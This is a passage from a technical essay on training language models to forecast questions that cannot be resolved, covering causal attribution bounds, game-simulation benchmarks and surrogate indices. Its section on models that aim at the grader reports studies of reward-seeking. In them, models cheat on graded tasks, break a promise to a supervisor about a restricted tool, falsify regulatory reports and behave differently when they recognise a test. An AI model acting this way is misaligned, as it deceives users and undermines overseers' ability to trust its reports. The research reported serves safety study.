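In the earlier shop example, with a prior of 20%, the owner blames the charge with probability 0.9 if it closed the shop and 0.6 if something else did. A rational forecaster is about to find out whether the owner blames the charge.

| The owner | Chance | New belief | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the charge | 66% | 27.3% | +7.3 points |
| Doesn't blame it | 34% | 5.9% | −14.1 points |

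The average change is 0.66 × 7.3 − 0.34 × 14.1, or 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. The forecaster will certainly change her mind, but someone who knows only her present belief can't predict which way she will move on average.

Now suppose a model starts at 80% on 100 questions and at 20% on another 100. After it reasons about them, the first group averages 86% and the second 14%. A straight line fits these changes:

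change = 0.2 × (p − 0.5)

The slope of 0.2 measures the bias. The model's reasoning tended to strengthen its initial belief, which can be seen without knowing any of the 200 answers. The study cites He and colleagues (2025) for the method and reports that models with more of this bias do worse at both forecasting and academic review.

Random variation in the model's first answers can hide the bias. If a model gives 80% when it would usually give 70%, its next answer will probably be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. A tester can avoid this by asking for the first belief several times, then using some of the answers to predict the change in belief and the others to measure it.

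A model can pass this test, with a slope of zero, and still be wrong. A model that never changes its mind has a slope of zero. Two rational models that start at 20% and 50% for the same shop also have slopes of zero, as does a model that predicts what an inquiry would conclude. The test is best at detecting a model that uses its reasoning to defend its first guess. A developer can compare the slope on unresolvable questions before and after outcome training.

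### Evidence from other checkable tasks

Research on mathematics and conversation gives a better idea of how far skills spread from tasks with answers to tasks without them. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the reward. One reward checked the answer. The other came from a reward model trained on human preferences to score whole replies. The last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a rival's on two tests of open-ended conversation.

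| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable mathematics made the model much better at conversation. Learning to chat can't be the whole explanation, because a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 example conversations scored only 2.6% on AlpacaEval 2. But the gain was far smaller than the gain from training directly on conversation, and more data didn't help. A model trained with checked answers on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, reached only 30.3%.

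This suggests that outcome training will help somewhat with unresolvable questions, but that adding more resolvable ones won't supply the rest of the benefit. The comparison favours the reward model, however, because its reward and the two tests all measure what a judge prefers. The tests don't measure whether an explanation of the shop's closure is correct, so the scores don't show which kind of training would help more with that.

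OpenAI found wider transfer when it rewarded good traits directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that OpenAI supplemented a model's regular training with a small share of conversations testing traits such as truthfulness, fairness and humility about what one knows. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health, and training without any health or science data improved results on health. Outcome training rewards calibration but not fairness or openness about reasoning, so its benefits may not spread as far.

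An experiment at Anthropic found a sharp limit to how far training carries over. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on other graded tasks. On ordinary requests, it behaved no worse than the normal version unless the prompt said that the answer would be graded and made the grader visible.

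It is reassuring if a model cheats only on graded tasks, but it might also confine its good habits to them, giving careful probabilities about next month's traffic while guessing about the shop. Skills do often carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, as Astral Codex Ten notes, or developers wouldn't bother with such training. The article discusses a theory from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who suggests that quick reflexes carry over but elaborate plans don't. If so, a habit of avoiding extreme probabilities should carry over to unresolvable questions more easily than a laborious method of gathering evidence.

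### Models that aim at the grader

A model that tries to please its grader behaves well as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such a model from one that does what its developers want. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learns that graders reward a certain way of writing code and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If *f* is the way of writing code, the measure is

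gap = (rate of *f* when the grader likes it and users don't) − (rate of *f* when users like it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. The comparison needs both copies because a model told only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

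They then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Its choices changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't one of the parties.

In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task.

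| Saved copy | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The effect also appeared when the model had to choose whether to falsify regulatory reports, according to the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

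The effect doesn't seem to be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its training on checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect. The original tests were mostly about programming, and nobody appears to have run them on a model trained to forecast.

A model's tendency to please its grader would do little visible harm on resolvable questions. Under a proper scoring rule, the way to please the grader of a traffic forecast is to give an honest probability of what the grader will record. No one grades the answer about the shop, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking approval then has nothing to tie its behaviour to what its developers intended. It might imagine a grader, perhaps one who likes confident stories or one who agrees with the user, and its answer would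 depend on which one it imagined.

In the transfer test, the tester should therefore also ask each stand-in question twice, once as an obvious exam that mentions scoring and once as a casual request from someone who wants to know. If the model does well only in the exam, its score is a poor guide to what users will get. The casual version must pass for a real request, because Højmark and colleagues saw models recognise tests and choose the answer the testers seemed to want.

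### Whether varied training helps

One way to improve transfer is to train on more varied questions, such as court rulings, harvests and company results as well as traffic. But a toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to end up seeking reward.

In a simplified example, practising a general strategy on one kind of question also strengthens it on every other kind, by a tenth as much, while a specialised trick gets stronger only on the kind where the model practises it. With one kind of question, the two grow equally fast. If a developer divides the same amount of practice equally among 51 kinds, the general strategy gets 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 6 times as much reinforcement on each kind as the trick does. A general strategy that was rare at the start can therefore overtake the trick if the training is varied enough.

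These numbers are only an illustration, and the published model has more parts. The model also assumes that seeking reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specialised skills do. Its author warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes experiments to measure these quantities. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) has since introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test the toy model's hypothesis.

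The same calculation favours any general strategy. One commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also spreads widely, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. In forecasting, checking how often similar things happened before is useful for both harvests and court rulings, and it would help with the shop. Predicting what the source that settles the question will publish, based on what it usually publishes, is just as general and earns at least as much reward, but it doesn't help with the shop. Varied training could strengthen both strategies, and forecasting scores alone wouldn't show which one had improved. A developer could train one copy of a model on narrow questions and another on varied ones, using equal computing, and compare how much worse each does when the stand-ins no longer look like an exam.

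## Extending the reward to counterfactuals and causal attributions

Some claims about causes resolve because someone can run an experiment. Suppose a city has 200 shopping streets with ten shops each, picks 100 of the streets by lottery, and charges cars to enter them. A year later, 12% of the shops on the streets with the charge have closed, compared with 8% on the other streets. The lottery makes the two sets of streets alike apart from chance differences, so the charge raised the closure rate by about 4 percentage points.

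A developer can train on that average effect. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock describes counterfactual history as imaginary control groups that people construct when they have little data. The uncharged streets are a real control group. But the trial measures how often shops close, not why a particular shop closed, so the furniture shop remains a harder case.

### How many closures the charge caused

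On the charged streets, 120 of 1,000 shops closed. Without the charge, about 80 would have closed, so the charge produced a net increase of about 40 closures. It may have caused more than 40 of the 120 closures, because it may also have saved some shops, such as a café that does better on a quiet street. For every shop it saved, it must have caused one more closure to produce the same net increase.

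| What would happen to 1,000 shops | If the charge saves none | If it saves as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Close with or without the charge | 80 | 0 |
| Close only with the charge | 40 | 120 |
| Close only without the charge | 0 | 80 |
| Stay open either way | 880 | 800 |
| Share of the 120 closures that the charge caused | 1/3 | All |

Both columns fit the trial perfectly. A larger trial wouldn't distinguish between them, because each shop either faced the charge or didn't, and nobody sees what it would have done otherwise. For a shop picked at random from the 120, the probability that the charge caused its closure is therefore between 1/3 and 1.

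The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl gave general formulas for such limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). If a lottery decides who faces the charge, and p₁ and p₀ are the closure rates with and without it, the probability that the charge caused a given closure is

at least max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁)

at most min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁)

In the example, the lower limit is 0.04/0.12 = 1/3. The upper limit is 1, because 0.92/0.12 is above 1 and a probability can't be. The upper limit can fall below 1 when closures are common. If 90% of shops closed with the charge and 60% without it, only 40 in every 100 would have survived without it, so the charge can have caused at most 40 of the 90 closures. The probability would then lie between 33% and 44%.

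Knowing more about the shops can also narrow the range. Suppose half of them depend on customers who drive.

| | Closed with the charge | Closed without it | Probability that the charge caused a closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops that depend on drivers | 20% | 6% | 70% to 100% |
| Other shops | 4% | 10% | 0% to 100% |
| All shops | 12% | 8% | 58% to 100% |

The overall closure rates are the same as before, but the lower limit for all closures has risen from 33% to 58%. If the furniture shop depends on drivers, its lower limit is 70%. The figures also show that the charge saved some of the other shops.

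When p₁ is larger than p₀, the lower limit equals 1 − p₀/p₁, which epidemiologists call the attributable fraction. Climate scientists use the same formula for extreme weather, with p₁ as the chance of a heatwave in today's climate and p₀ as the chance in a climate without human emissions. Peter Stott and colleagues (2004) studied Europe's hot summer of 2003 and concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer, which implies a fraction of at least one half.

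Treating the fraction as the probability that emissions caused a particular heatwave also requires assuming that emissions never prevent a heatwave that would otherwise have happened. This assumption is reasonable for heat but much less so for shops. Climate scientists also can't assign emissions by lottery, so they estimate p₀ from simulations of a climate that nobody has observed.

### Training on trial results

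A trial's estimate is a workable target even though it is noisy. With 1,000 shops in each group, its standard error is about 1.3 points, or more if shops on the same street tend to fail together. Suppose the model predicts an effect *m*, the true effect is *t*, and the penalty is the squared distance between *m* and the trial's estimate. If the estimate is right on average, the expected penalty is

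(m − t)² + (standard error)²

The second term is about 1.8 whatever the model predicts, so the best prediction is still the true effect. A model that predicts no effect when the true effect is 4 points loses a further 16.

A developer can also reward estimates for particular kinds of shop, using the fate of each shop in the trial. Each street had an even chance of being charged. Give a shop the number +2 if it closed on a charged street, −2 if it closed on an uncharged one, and 0 if it stayed open. The average of these numbers is

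0.5 × 0.12 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.08 × 2 = 0.04

This is exactly the effect of the charge. The same holds for any group of shops a model can recognise from facts recorded before the lottery. If the penalty is the squared distance between the model's estimate and the shop's number, the best estimate for shops that depend on drivers is the charge's average effect on them, even though nobody observes its effect on any single shop. But the signal is weak. A model that estimates 4 points beats one that estimates 0 by only 0.0016 per shop, and it takes about 4,000 shops for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

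The uncharged streets show which shops close without the charge. Suppose the model reads each shop's accounts from before the lottery and states the probability that the shop will close if the city does not impose the charge on its street. The developer can apply the ordinary Brier reward to the forecasts for the uncharged streets. Because a lottery chose the streets, a model whose forecasts are calibrated on the uncharged streets should also be calibrated about what would have happened on the charged streets without the charge.

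These forecasts still don't show whether the charge caused a particular closure. Before the year begins, a typical shop has an 8% chance of closing without the charge. Once we learn that it closed with the charge in place, the chance that it would have closed anyway could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

A trial can show that a model's attributions are wrong in aggregate. If the model gives each of the 120 closed shops a probability that the charge caused the closure, those probabilities should add up to at least 40, apart from sampling error. A total of 25 means that the probabilities are too low overall, but it doesn't show which shops the model got wrong. Totals of 50 and 110 are both consistent with the trial, so a reward based on this check would be the same for both.

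| Causal claim | What a developer can score it against |
|---|---|
| The charge's average effect in the trial | The trial's estimate |
| Its average effect on shops that depend on drivers | The fate of many such shops on both sets of streets |
| One shop's chance of closing if its street stays free | Closures on the uncharged streets |
| The average effect in a city that held no lottery | An estimate that depends on assumptions |
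| Whether the charge closed the shop on Station Road | Only the limits for similar shops |

Average effects in trials are therefore good training targets, unlike attributions for single events. Human forecasts of trials also leave room for improvement. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023) asked a group that included PhD students and faculty to forecast a field trial, and the forecasts were inaccurate.

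A bigger problem is that outcome training uses thousands of questions, and few policies are assigned by lottery. If journals prefer trials that found an effect, a model trained on published results will overestimate effects. Developers can avoid this by writing the question when researchers register a trial and keeping it whatever the result. A trial's result may also not apply outside the trial. If shoppers avoid the charged streets by going to the uncharged ones, the difference between the two overstates the effect of charging on every street.

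Older trials would add to the supply, but a model may have read their results. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by changing the names and shifting the dates in accounts of five real events, including the dispute over a US ban on TikTok, and then asking models to predict the rest of each story. It calls the disguised stories counterfactual worlds, but what happens in them is unchanged and the answers come from the real events, so the benchmark doesn't test counterfactuals in the sense used here. Restoring the real names and dates raised scores on its probability questions by only 1 point out of 100 on average, so memory seems to matter little for these events.

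A developer could disguise old trials in the same way, but would first need to change the benchmark's scoring. It uses the unsquared distance between the probability and the outcome, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their probabilities.

### FOCUS

Researchers can't assign wars or alliances at random, but they can run a simulated history many times on a computer. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used this idea in a programme called FOCUS. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that organisations draw lessons from claims about what would have worked in the past, and that there had been little research on how accurate such claims are.

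Quartz described the first round in 2020. Forecasters read a long report on one run of a simulation and then estimated what would have happened if something had been different. In one game of Civilization V, the Inca were by far the most powerful civilization at turn 500. One question was whether the Inca would still have held that position if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could run the game repeatedly with and without the river and compare the results.

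*Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* explains that the researchers chose Civilization V because, like real history, it is complex and partly random, and early events shape later ones. The game also provides as much data as they want, which real history cannot.

Four teams competed. Tetlock's Good Judgment team had picked 30 "superforecasters" for their record of forecasting real political events. Over a year, they answered 100 questions about four simulations, and their accuracy was 0.6 standard deviations above that of a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A team from the research company Raytheon BBN, which used members of the public and an eight-step procedure, scored 0.37 standard deviations above the students. A team from Charles River Analytics, another research company, did about as well as the students. On a simulated pandemic, the superforecasters also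 beat epidemiologists who knew that kind of model.

The superforecasters' skill thus seems to have carried over from real politics to games, although they also differed from the students in ways other than forecasting experience. A developer who trains a model on games needs skill to carry over in the opposite direction, from games to real politics, which Tetlock called a leap of faith.

Few results from FOCUS have reached journals. Quartz noted in 2020 that none had yet, and none of the publications listed in Tetlock's *Vita* (2025) appears from its title to report any. IARPA says in its summary that hundreds of people took part and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no scores there.

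*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville et al., 2021), a poster about an IARPA-funded competition that was almost certainly part of FOCUS, reports on teams of three that answered what-if questions about simulated games. Averaging each member's early and final forecasts improved the team's error score by 0.0066 compared with averaging only the final ones. Giving more weight to members who were more accurate about factual outcomes made it worse by 0.0019. Differences this small may be noise, but they give no sign that the people who are most accurate about what happened are also best at judging what would have happened.

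### Editing a saved game

Language models can answer far more of these questions than people can. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. A model reads about 300 lines of text and some maps describing a game at turn 60, then forecasts what will be true up to 210 turns later. The game then continues, which reveals the answers. The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 worlds, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

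These are ordinary forecasts. To get counterfactual answers, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game, changed one thing in the copy and let it run. The two changes they tried were switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

Editing the game avoids the problem with mask mandates, where governments acted because deaths were already high. Civilizations that become republics during normal play may already be richer than the others, so comparing the two groups mixes the effects of becoming a republic with its causes. When the researchers impose the change, nothing inside the game causes it. In Pearl's notation, ordinary comparisons estimate P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X happened, and edits give P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when someone makes X happen.

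Telling each of nine models about the edit moved its forecasts closer to what happened in the edited game. The average gain ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A control with Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine, is less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with an empty condition that changed nothing in the game, but it rose to 0.360 with the real republic condition. Lee and colleagues conclude that the content of the condition matters, not just the word "if". But 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always answering 50%, so it was responding to the content badly.

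Lee and colleagues describe the two edits as demonstrations, not a full-scale test. They also warn that Freeciv is a simplified world whose computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting it may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

They suggest running the same world many times and scoring forecasts against how often an event happens. This would help training even more than evaluation. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 scored on a single outcome beats one of 0.6 by 0.01 on average, but that advantage has a standard deviation of 0.09. With 100 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.009, so the better forecast earns the higher reward far more reliably.

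Even then, rewarding forecasts about edited games teaches a model little about the effects of the edits. If an edit raises the chance of a war from 40% to 45%, a model that ignores the edit and says 40% loses only 0.05² = 0.0025. A developer who wants the model to learn effects should ask for the probabilities with and without the edit and reward the accuracy of the difference between them.

### Scoring the size of an effect

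*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) scores that difference directly. The benchmark has 475 Freeciv worlds and three levels of task: forecasting the game as it stands, inferring hidden facts such as how aggressive a civilization's programmed personality is, and predicting the effects of edits. The game's files record the hidden facts, so the researchers can check the models' answers.

For each intervention, the researchers run four copies of a saved game. One has no edit, one repeats the unedited run as a check, one has a real edit, and one has a sham edit that should change little. For example, one real edit adds 90 to a civilization's aggression setting, and its sham adds 3. There are eleven kinds of edit, from destroying a city to changing how often disasters strike.

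The score for effect size is called Capture. The predicted effect is the model's forecast for the edited game minus its forecast for the unedited one, and the actual effect is the same difference between the two runs. Leaving out some rescaling,

Capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effect|)

Suppose an edit changes a civilization's number of cities by +4, −2 and +2 in three games, so the actual effects add up to 8 if we ignore their signs.

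| Predictions | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Total error | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | +4 | −2 | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right direction, too small | +3 | −1 | +1 | 3 | 0.63 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Right direction, too large | +10 | −6 | +4 | 12 | −0.5 |

A model can get the direction of every effect right and still score lower than one that always predicts no effect, which scores 0. In the benchmark's main setting, where models see reports on every civilization, all eleven models scored below 0. Nine scored below −0.3, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Luck in the game limits even a perfect predictor of effects to about +0.39, but it can't explain the negative scores, because predicting no effect scores 0 regardless of luck.

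The models overreacted. They changed their forecasts about as much after sham edits as after real ones, and between 17% and 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice the correct size. Most models still predicted the direction better than chance, and Opus 5 was right 65% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 unaided and +0.13 when given software tools and a manual on the game's rules and on patterns from 447 other worlds. With this help, it also reacted far more strongly to real edits than to sham ones. So the reports contained enough evidence to do better, and the model could use it once it had the manual and the tools.

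Li and colleagues conclude that skill at forecasting doesn't reliably extend to interventions. Their scores support this better for direction than for Capture. Across the eleven models, the ranking by forecasts of quantities has a correlation of about 0.75 with the ranking by Capture, but only about 0.27 with the ranking by direction. GLM-5.3, the best forecaster of quantities, matched the assisted system at that task, yet its Capture was −0.25 and it got only 57% of directions right.

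Advice to a player followed a similar pattern. Four models helped another model revise its plans in the game. Kimi K3 forecast best, but its advice lowered the player's average score, while advice from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised it. Four models are too few to establish a trend. These comparisons are also between different models, so they don't show how training one model on forecasts would change its predictions about interventions.

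Capture would need one change for use in training, which is to penalize squared distance instead of plain distance. A penalty based on plain distance rewards predicting the median effect, not the average. Suppose an edit adds one city with probability 60% and six cities with probability 40%. The average effect is three cities, but predicting three gives an expected distance of 2.4, while predicting one gives only 2. With squared distance, predicting three has the lower expected penalty, 6 compared with 10.

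A game also lets a developer check an answer's intermediate steps as well as its final number. Li and colleagues asked models to predict intermediate steps before giving a forecast, or to write a small simulation that produced both. Between 4.7% and 9.5% of the predictions they compared had a good final answer but intermediate steps no better than a simple trend. Writing a simulation improved GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions about interventions the most. The reward in ordinary outcome training depends only on the probability, so rewarding correct intermediate steps would extend it to some of the explanation.

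### Why one closure is still hard, even in a simulation

In a simulated city, the developer can remove the charge and rerun the year to see whether a shop that closed now survives. But if the simulation uses fresh random numbers each time, the shop may survive through luck. Many such runs only reproduce the trial's closure rates for similar shops, 12% with the charge and 8% without it, so the probability that the charge caused this shop to close can again be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

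The developer can instead repeat the year with the same random numbers. This gives a definite answer for every shop, but the answer depends on how the programmer used the numbers. Suppose two programmers each give every shop a random number between 0 and 1.

| | A shop closes with the charge if its number is | A shop closes without the charge if its number is | Closures that the charge caused |
|---|---|---|---|
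| City A | Below 0.12 | Below 0.08 | 1/3 |
| City B | Below 0.12 | Above 0.92 | All |

Both cities have closure rates of 12% with the charge and 8% without it, so no trial could show which is more like a real city. But a model trained on City A would learn that the charge caused a third of closures, and one trained on City B would learn that it caused them all. The programmer would have unintentionally chosen which of these the model learned.

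Freeciv doesn't keep random outcomes fixed after an edit, because a change to the game can alter which random number each later event uses. Li and colleagues compared saved turns from runs with sham edits to those from runs without edits, and only 13% were identical.

The choice of random numbers matters less when causes leave traces. In a simulation that tracks each customer, the records might show that the furniture shop lost forty drivers in the month the charge began and never replaced them. If facts like these almost determine whether a shop survives, City A's programmer and City B's would agree about nearly every closure. The same is usually true of a fault in a computer program. Developers who want training examples of causal attribution should start with cases like these and check whether the answers stay the same when the random numbers are used differently.

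### From games to real questions

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on edited games and then tested it on real causal questions. The closest work is on models trained to predict the consequences of an action or event. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* describes a small model adapted to predict how other people will respond to an action in a conversation or similar setting, with a probability for each kind of response.

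*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts how markets will move after an event. Users can give it a hypothetical event, but the paper warns that the resulting comparison is conditional and not truly counterfactual.

Models that score higher in games also tend to score higher on real forecasts. Li and colleagues found that game scores had correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with four public rankings, using four to six models for each. But for the same models, a general index of AI ability predicted three of the four rankings better than the game scores did. The rankings also cover only questions that resolve, so they can't show whether skill with interventions in games carries over to real interventions.

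The transfer could fail in several ways. One is that training mainly teaches the model the contents of the Freeciv manual, which accounted for part of the assisted system's gain. The model would then get much better at Freeciv without improving on questions about congestion charges. Testing it in a different game would reveal this.

A model might also learn how large effects usually are in the game. The developer chooses the edits and may leave out those that do nothing, because they make dull training questions. A model could then come to expect every intervention to matter, although many real policies change little. Including many sham edits, and real edits with small effects, would reduce this bias, but nobody knows what mix of effect sizes would match real policies.

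People in real cities also plan ahead. Shops may move before a charge begins, drivers may change their hours, and the council may lower the price if trade suffers. Freeciv's computer players can't learn about a policy in advance and campaign against it. A user who asks about a real charge will also usually supply figures from a city that chose to introduce it, so the model has to allow for the reasons behind that choice, and an imposed edit gives it no practice at doing so.

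A useful experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same games with equal computing, one to forecast the unedited games and the other to predict the effects of edits. The developer would then run the transfer test described earlier on both copies, using real trials that finished after the models' training text ends as the stand-in questions. If the copy trained on edits predicts interventions better than the other copy in a new game but not in the trials, it would have learned something general about games that doesn't apply to real policies. If it also does better on the trials, its answers about average effects in cities without a lottery deserve more trust.

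## Extending the reward to long-term effects

A lottery among shopping streets produces a result after a year, but it takes more than thirty years to find out whether children living in the zone in 2060 have healthier lungs than children who lived there in 2026. A developer who wants to train a model on that claim needs an earlier signal. Three methods can supply one, but each depends on an assumption that is hard to check before the outcome is known.

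| Method | What the developer can observe early | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Early indicator | Whether some informative event happens by, say, 2030 | Somebody has correctly judged how far the event should move the long-term forecast |
| Surrogate index | A policy's effect on something measurable now, such as air pollution | The policy affects the outcome only through what is measured, and the link is the same as in older data |
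| Partial scoring | That an event hasn't happened yet | Forecasters who do well on the early years also do well on the later ones |

### Early indicators

Suppose a forecaster gives the lung claim a probability of 0.30. One possible indicator is whether fine-particle pollution in the zone falls by a quarter by 2030, which she gives a 0.40 chance. If it does, she will raise her probability for the lung claim to 0.45, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.20. These probabilities are consistent because 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.30.

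Her uncertainty about the lung claim, measured as a variance, is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. This is also the Brier score she can expect. Learning the indicator reduces it by the average squared change in her forecast:

0.4 × (0.45 − 0.30)² + 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.009 + 0.006 = 0.015

The indicator therefore removes about 7% of the uncertainty. An event that would change her forecast more can still remove less uncertainty if it is unlikely. For example, an event that would raise her forecast to 0.90 but has a 1% chance of happening removes less than 2%.

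The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding good indicators. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them working on risks from AI, and three superforecasters about the long-term claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee named events that were reasonably likely and would change their forecast a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a branch for each result and a revised probability at the end of each branch.

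The researchers turned the interviews into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and their forecasts helped the researchers choose questions for a longer survey, which took about 20 minutes per question. The researchers then compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. But the amounts were small. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best one resolving by 2030 removed 3.6%, and the best popular question 0.28%. (These figures use a logarithmic measure of uncertainty, on which the pollution indicator above would remove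 about 6%.)

The sample was only eight people, and a single strong opinion sometimes dominated a question's average. More fundamentally, the figures come entirely from conditional probabilities, like the 0.45 and 0.20 above, that nobody has scored. They measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not how much they should. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up when the questions start to resolve in 2030, to see whether forecasters update as they said they would. That follow-up still wouldn't test whether the planned updates were right.

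A developer can train a model to forecast the indicator because that question resolves. To reward the long-term forecast too, the developer can set a target of 0.45 if pollution falls by a quarter and 0.20 if it doesn't, then penalise the squared distance between the forecast and the target. If pollution has a 40% chance of falling by a quarter, the best forecast under this reward is 0.30. If the person who supplied the 0.45 should have said 0.60, the correct forecast is 0.36, but 0.30 still earns the highest expected reward and nothing in training reveals the mistake.

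The model being trained shouldn't supply the conditional probabilities. It could set both to 0.30, as if the indicator made no difference, and then match its own target every time.

### The surrogate index

Economists have a method for estimating the link between early indicators and a long-term outcome from data instead of opinion. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. One comes from a trial and records who received the treatment and the early indicators. The other is older and records the indicators and the long-term outcome, but not who was treated.

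From the older data, the researcher learns to predict the outcome *Y* from the indicators *S* and background facts *X*, such as age. The prediction is called the surrogate index:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The researcher then computes the index for everyone in the trial. If a lottery decided who was treated,

long-term effect = average index of the treated − average index of the untreated

When a straight line describes the link, and background facts don't matter, this becomes

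long-term effect = γ × (average S of the treated − average S of the untreated)

where γ is the change in the outcome for each unit of the indicator.

Suppose a city charges cars on streets chosen by lottery, and two years later the air on those streets contains 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, compared with 12 on the other streets. Suppose also that an older study followed children for thirty years and found that each extra microgram in childhood was associated with a lung capacity 0.5 points lower, as a percentage of what is normal for the person's height. The estimated effect of the charge is −0.5 × (10 − 12), or a gain of 1 point, and the developer has this estimate decades before the children grow up.

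The estimate is right only if the charge affects lungs solely through the particles. If the charge also leads more children to walk to school, and the exercise adds 0.6 points, the true effect is 1.6 but the index still gives 1. If, instead, families who pay the charge heat their homes less, and the damp subtracts 1.3 points, the true effect is −0.3 and the index has the wrong sign. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes users more active in the short term and more likely to leave in the long term.

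The older data can also mislead. If poorer families live on the dirtiest roads and smoke more, part of the 0.5 is due to smoking. If cleaner air alone adds only 0.3 points per microgram, the charge adds 0.6 points and the index overstates the benefit by two thirds. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases like this one, with hidden common causes. The link must also be the same now as when the older data were collected, and it may not be if today's particles come from brakes and tyres instead of exhausts.

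Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets can't be used to test these assumptions together. A test needs long-term outcomes for at least some people whose treatment is known. Measuring more indicators makes the assumptions easier to believe, because a researcher who also measures exercise and damp captures more of the ways the charge could affect the lungs.

### How the index compares with real long-term results

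A job-training programme for welfare recipients in California provides an unusually good test of predicting long-term effects from early results, because researchers assigned people at random in the late 1980s and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict this figure from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using the relationship between early and long-term results in three other places.

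| Early data used | Surrogate index | Average effect on employment so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 18 months | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 3 years | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came very close to the actual nine-year average. Assuming that the early effect would last gave almost double that average, because the effect faded. But a researcher at the time would not have known that 18 months of data was enough and three months was far too little. The nine-year average also includes the first 18 months, so the early data covered a sixth of the period being estimated. There is no such overlap between pollution at age five and lung capacity at age 35.

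Online companies have much more experience with shorter horizons. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, including Netflix, Pinterest and Meta. In 200 Netflix experiments, launch decisions made after two weeks matched those made after two months 95% of the time. The indicator was an early measurement of the outcome itself, and it is often hard to find a better one.

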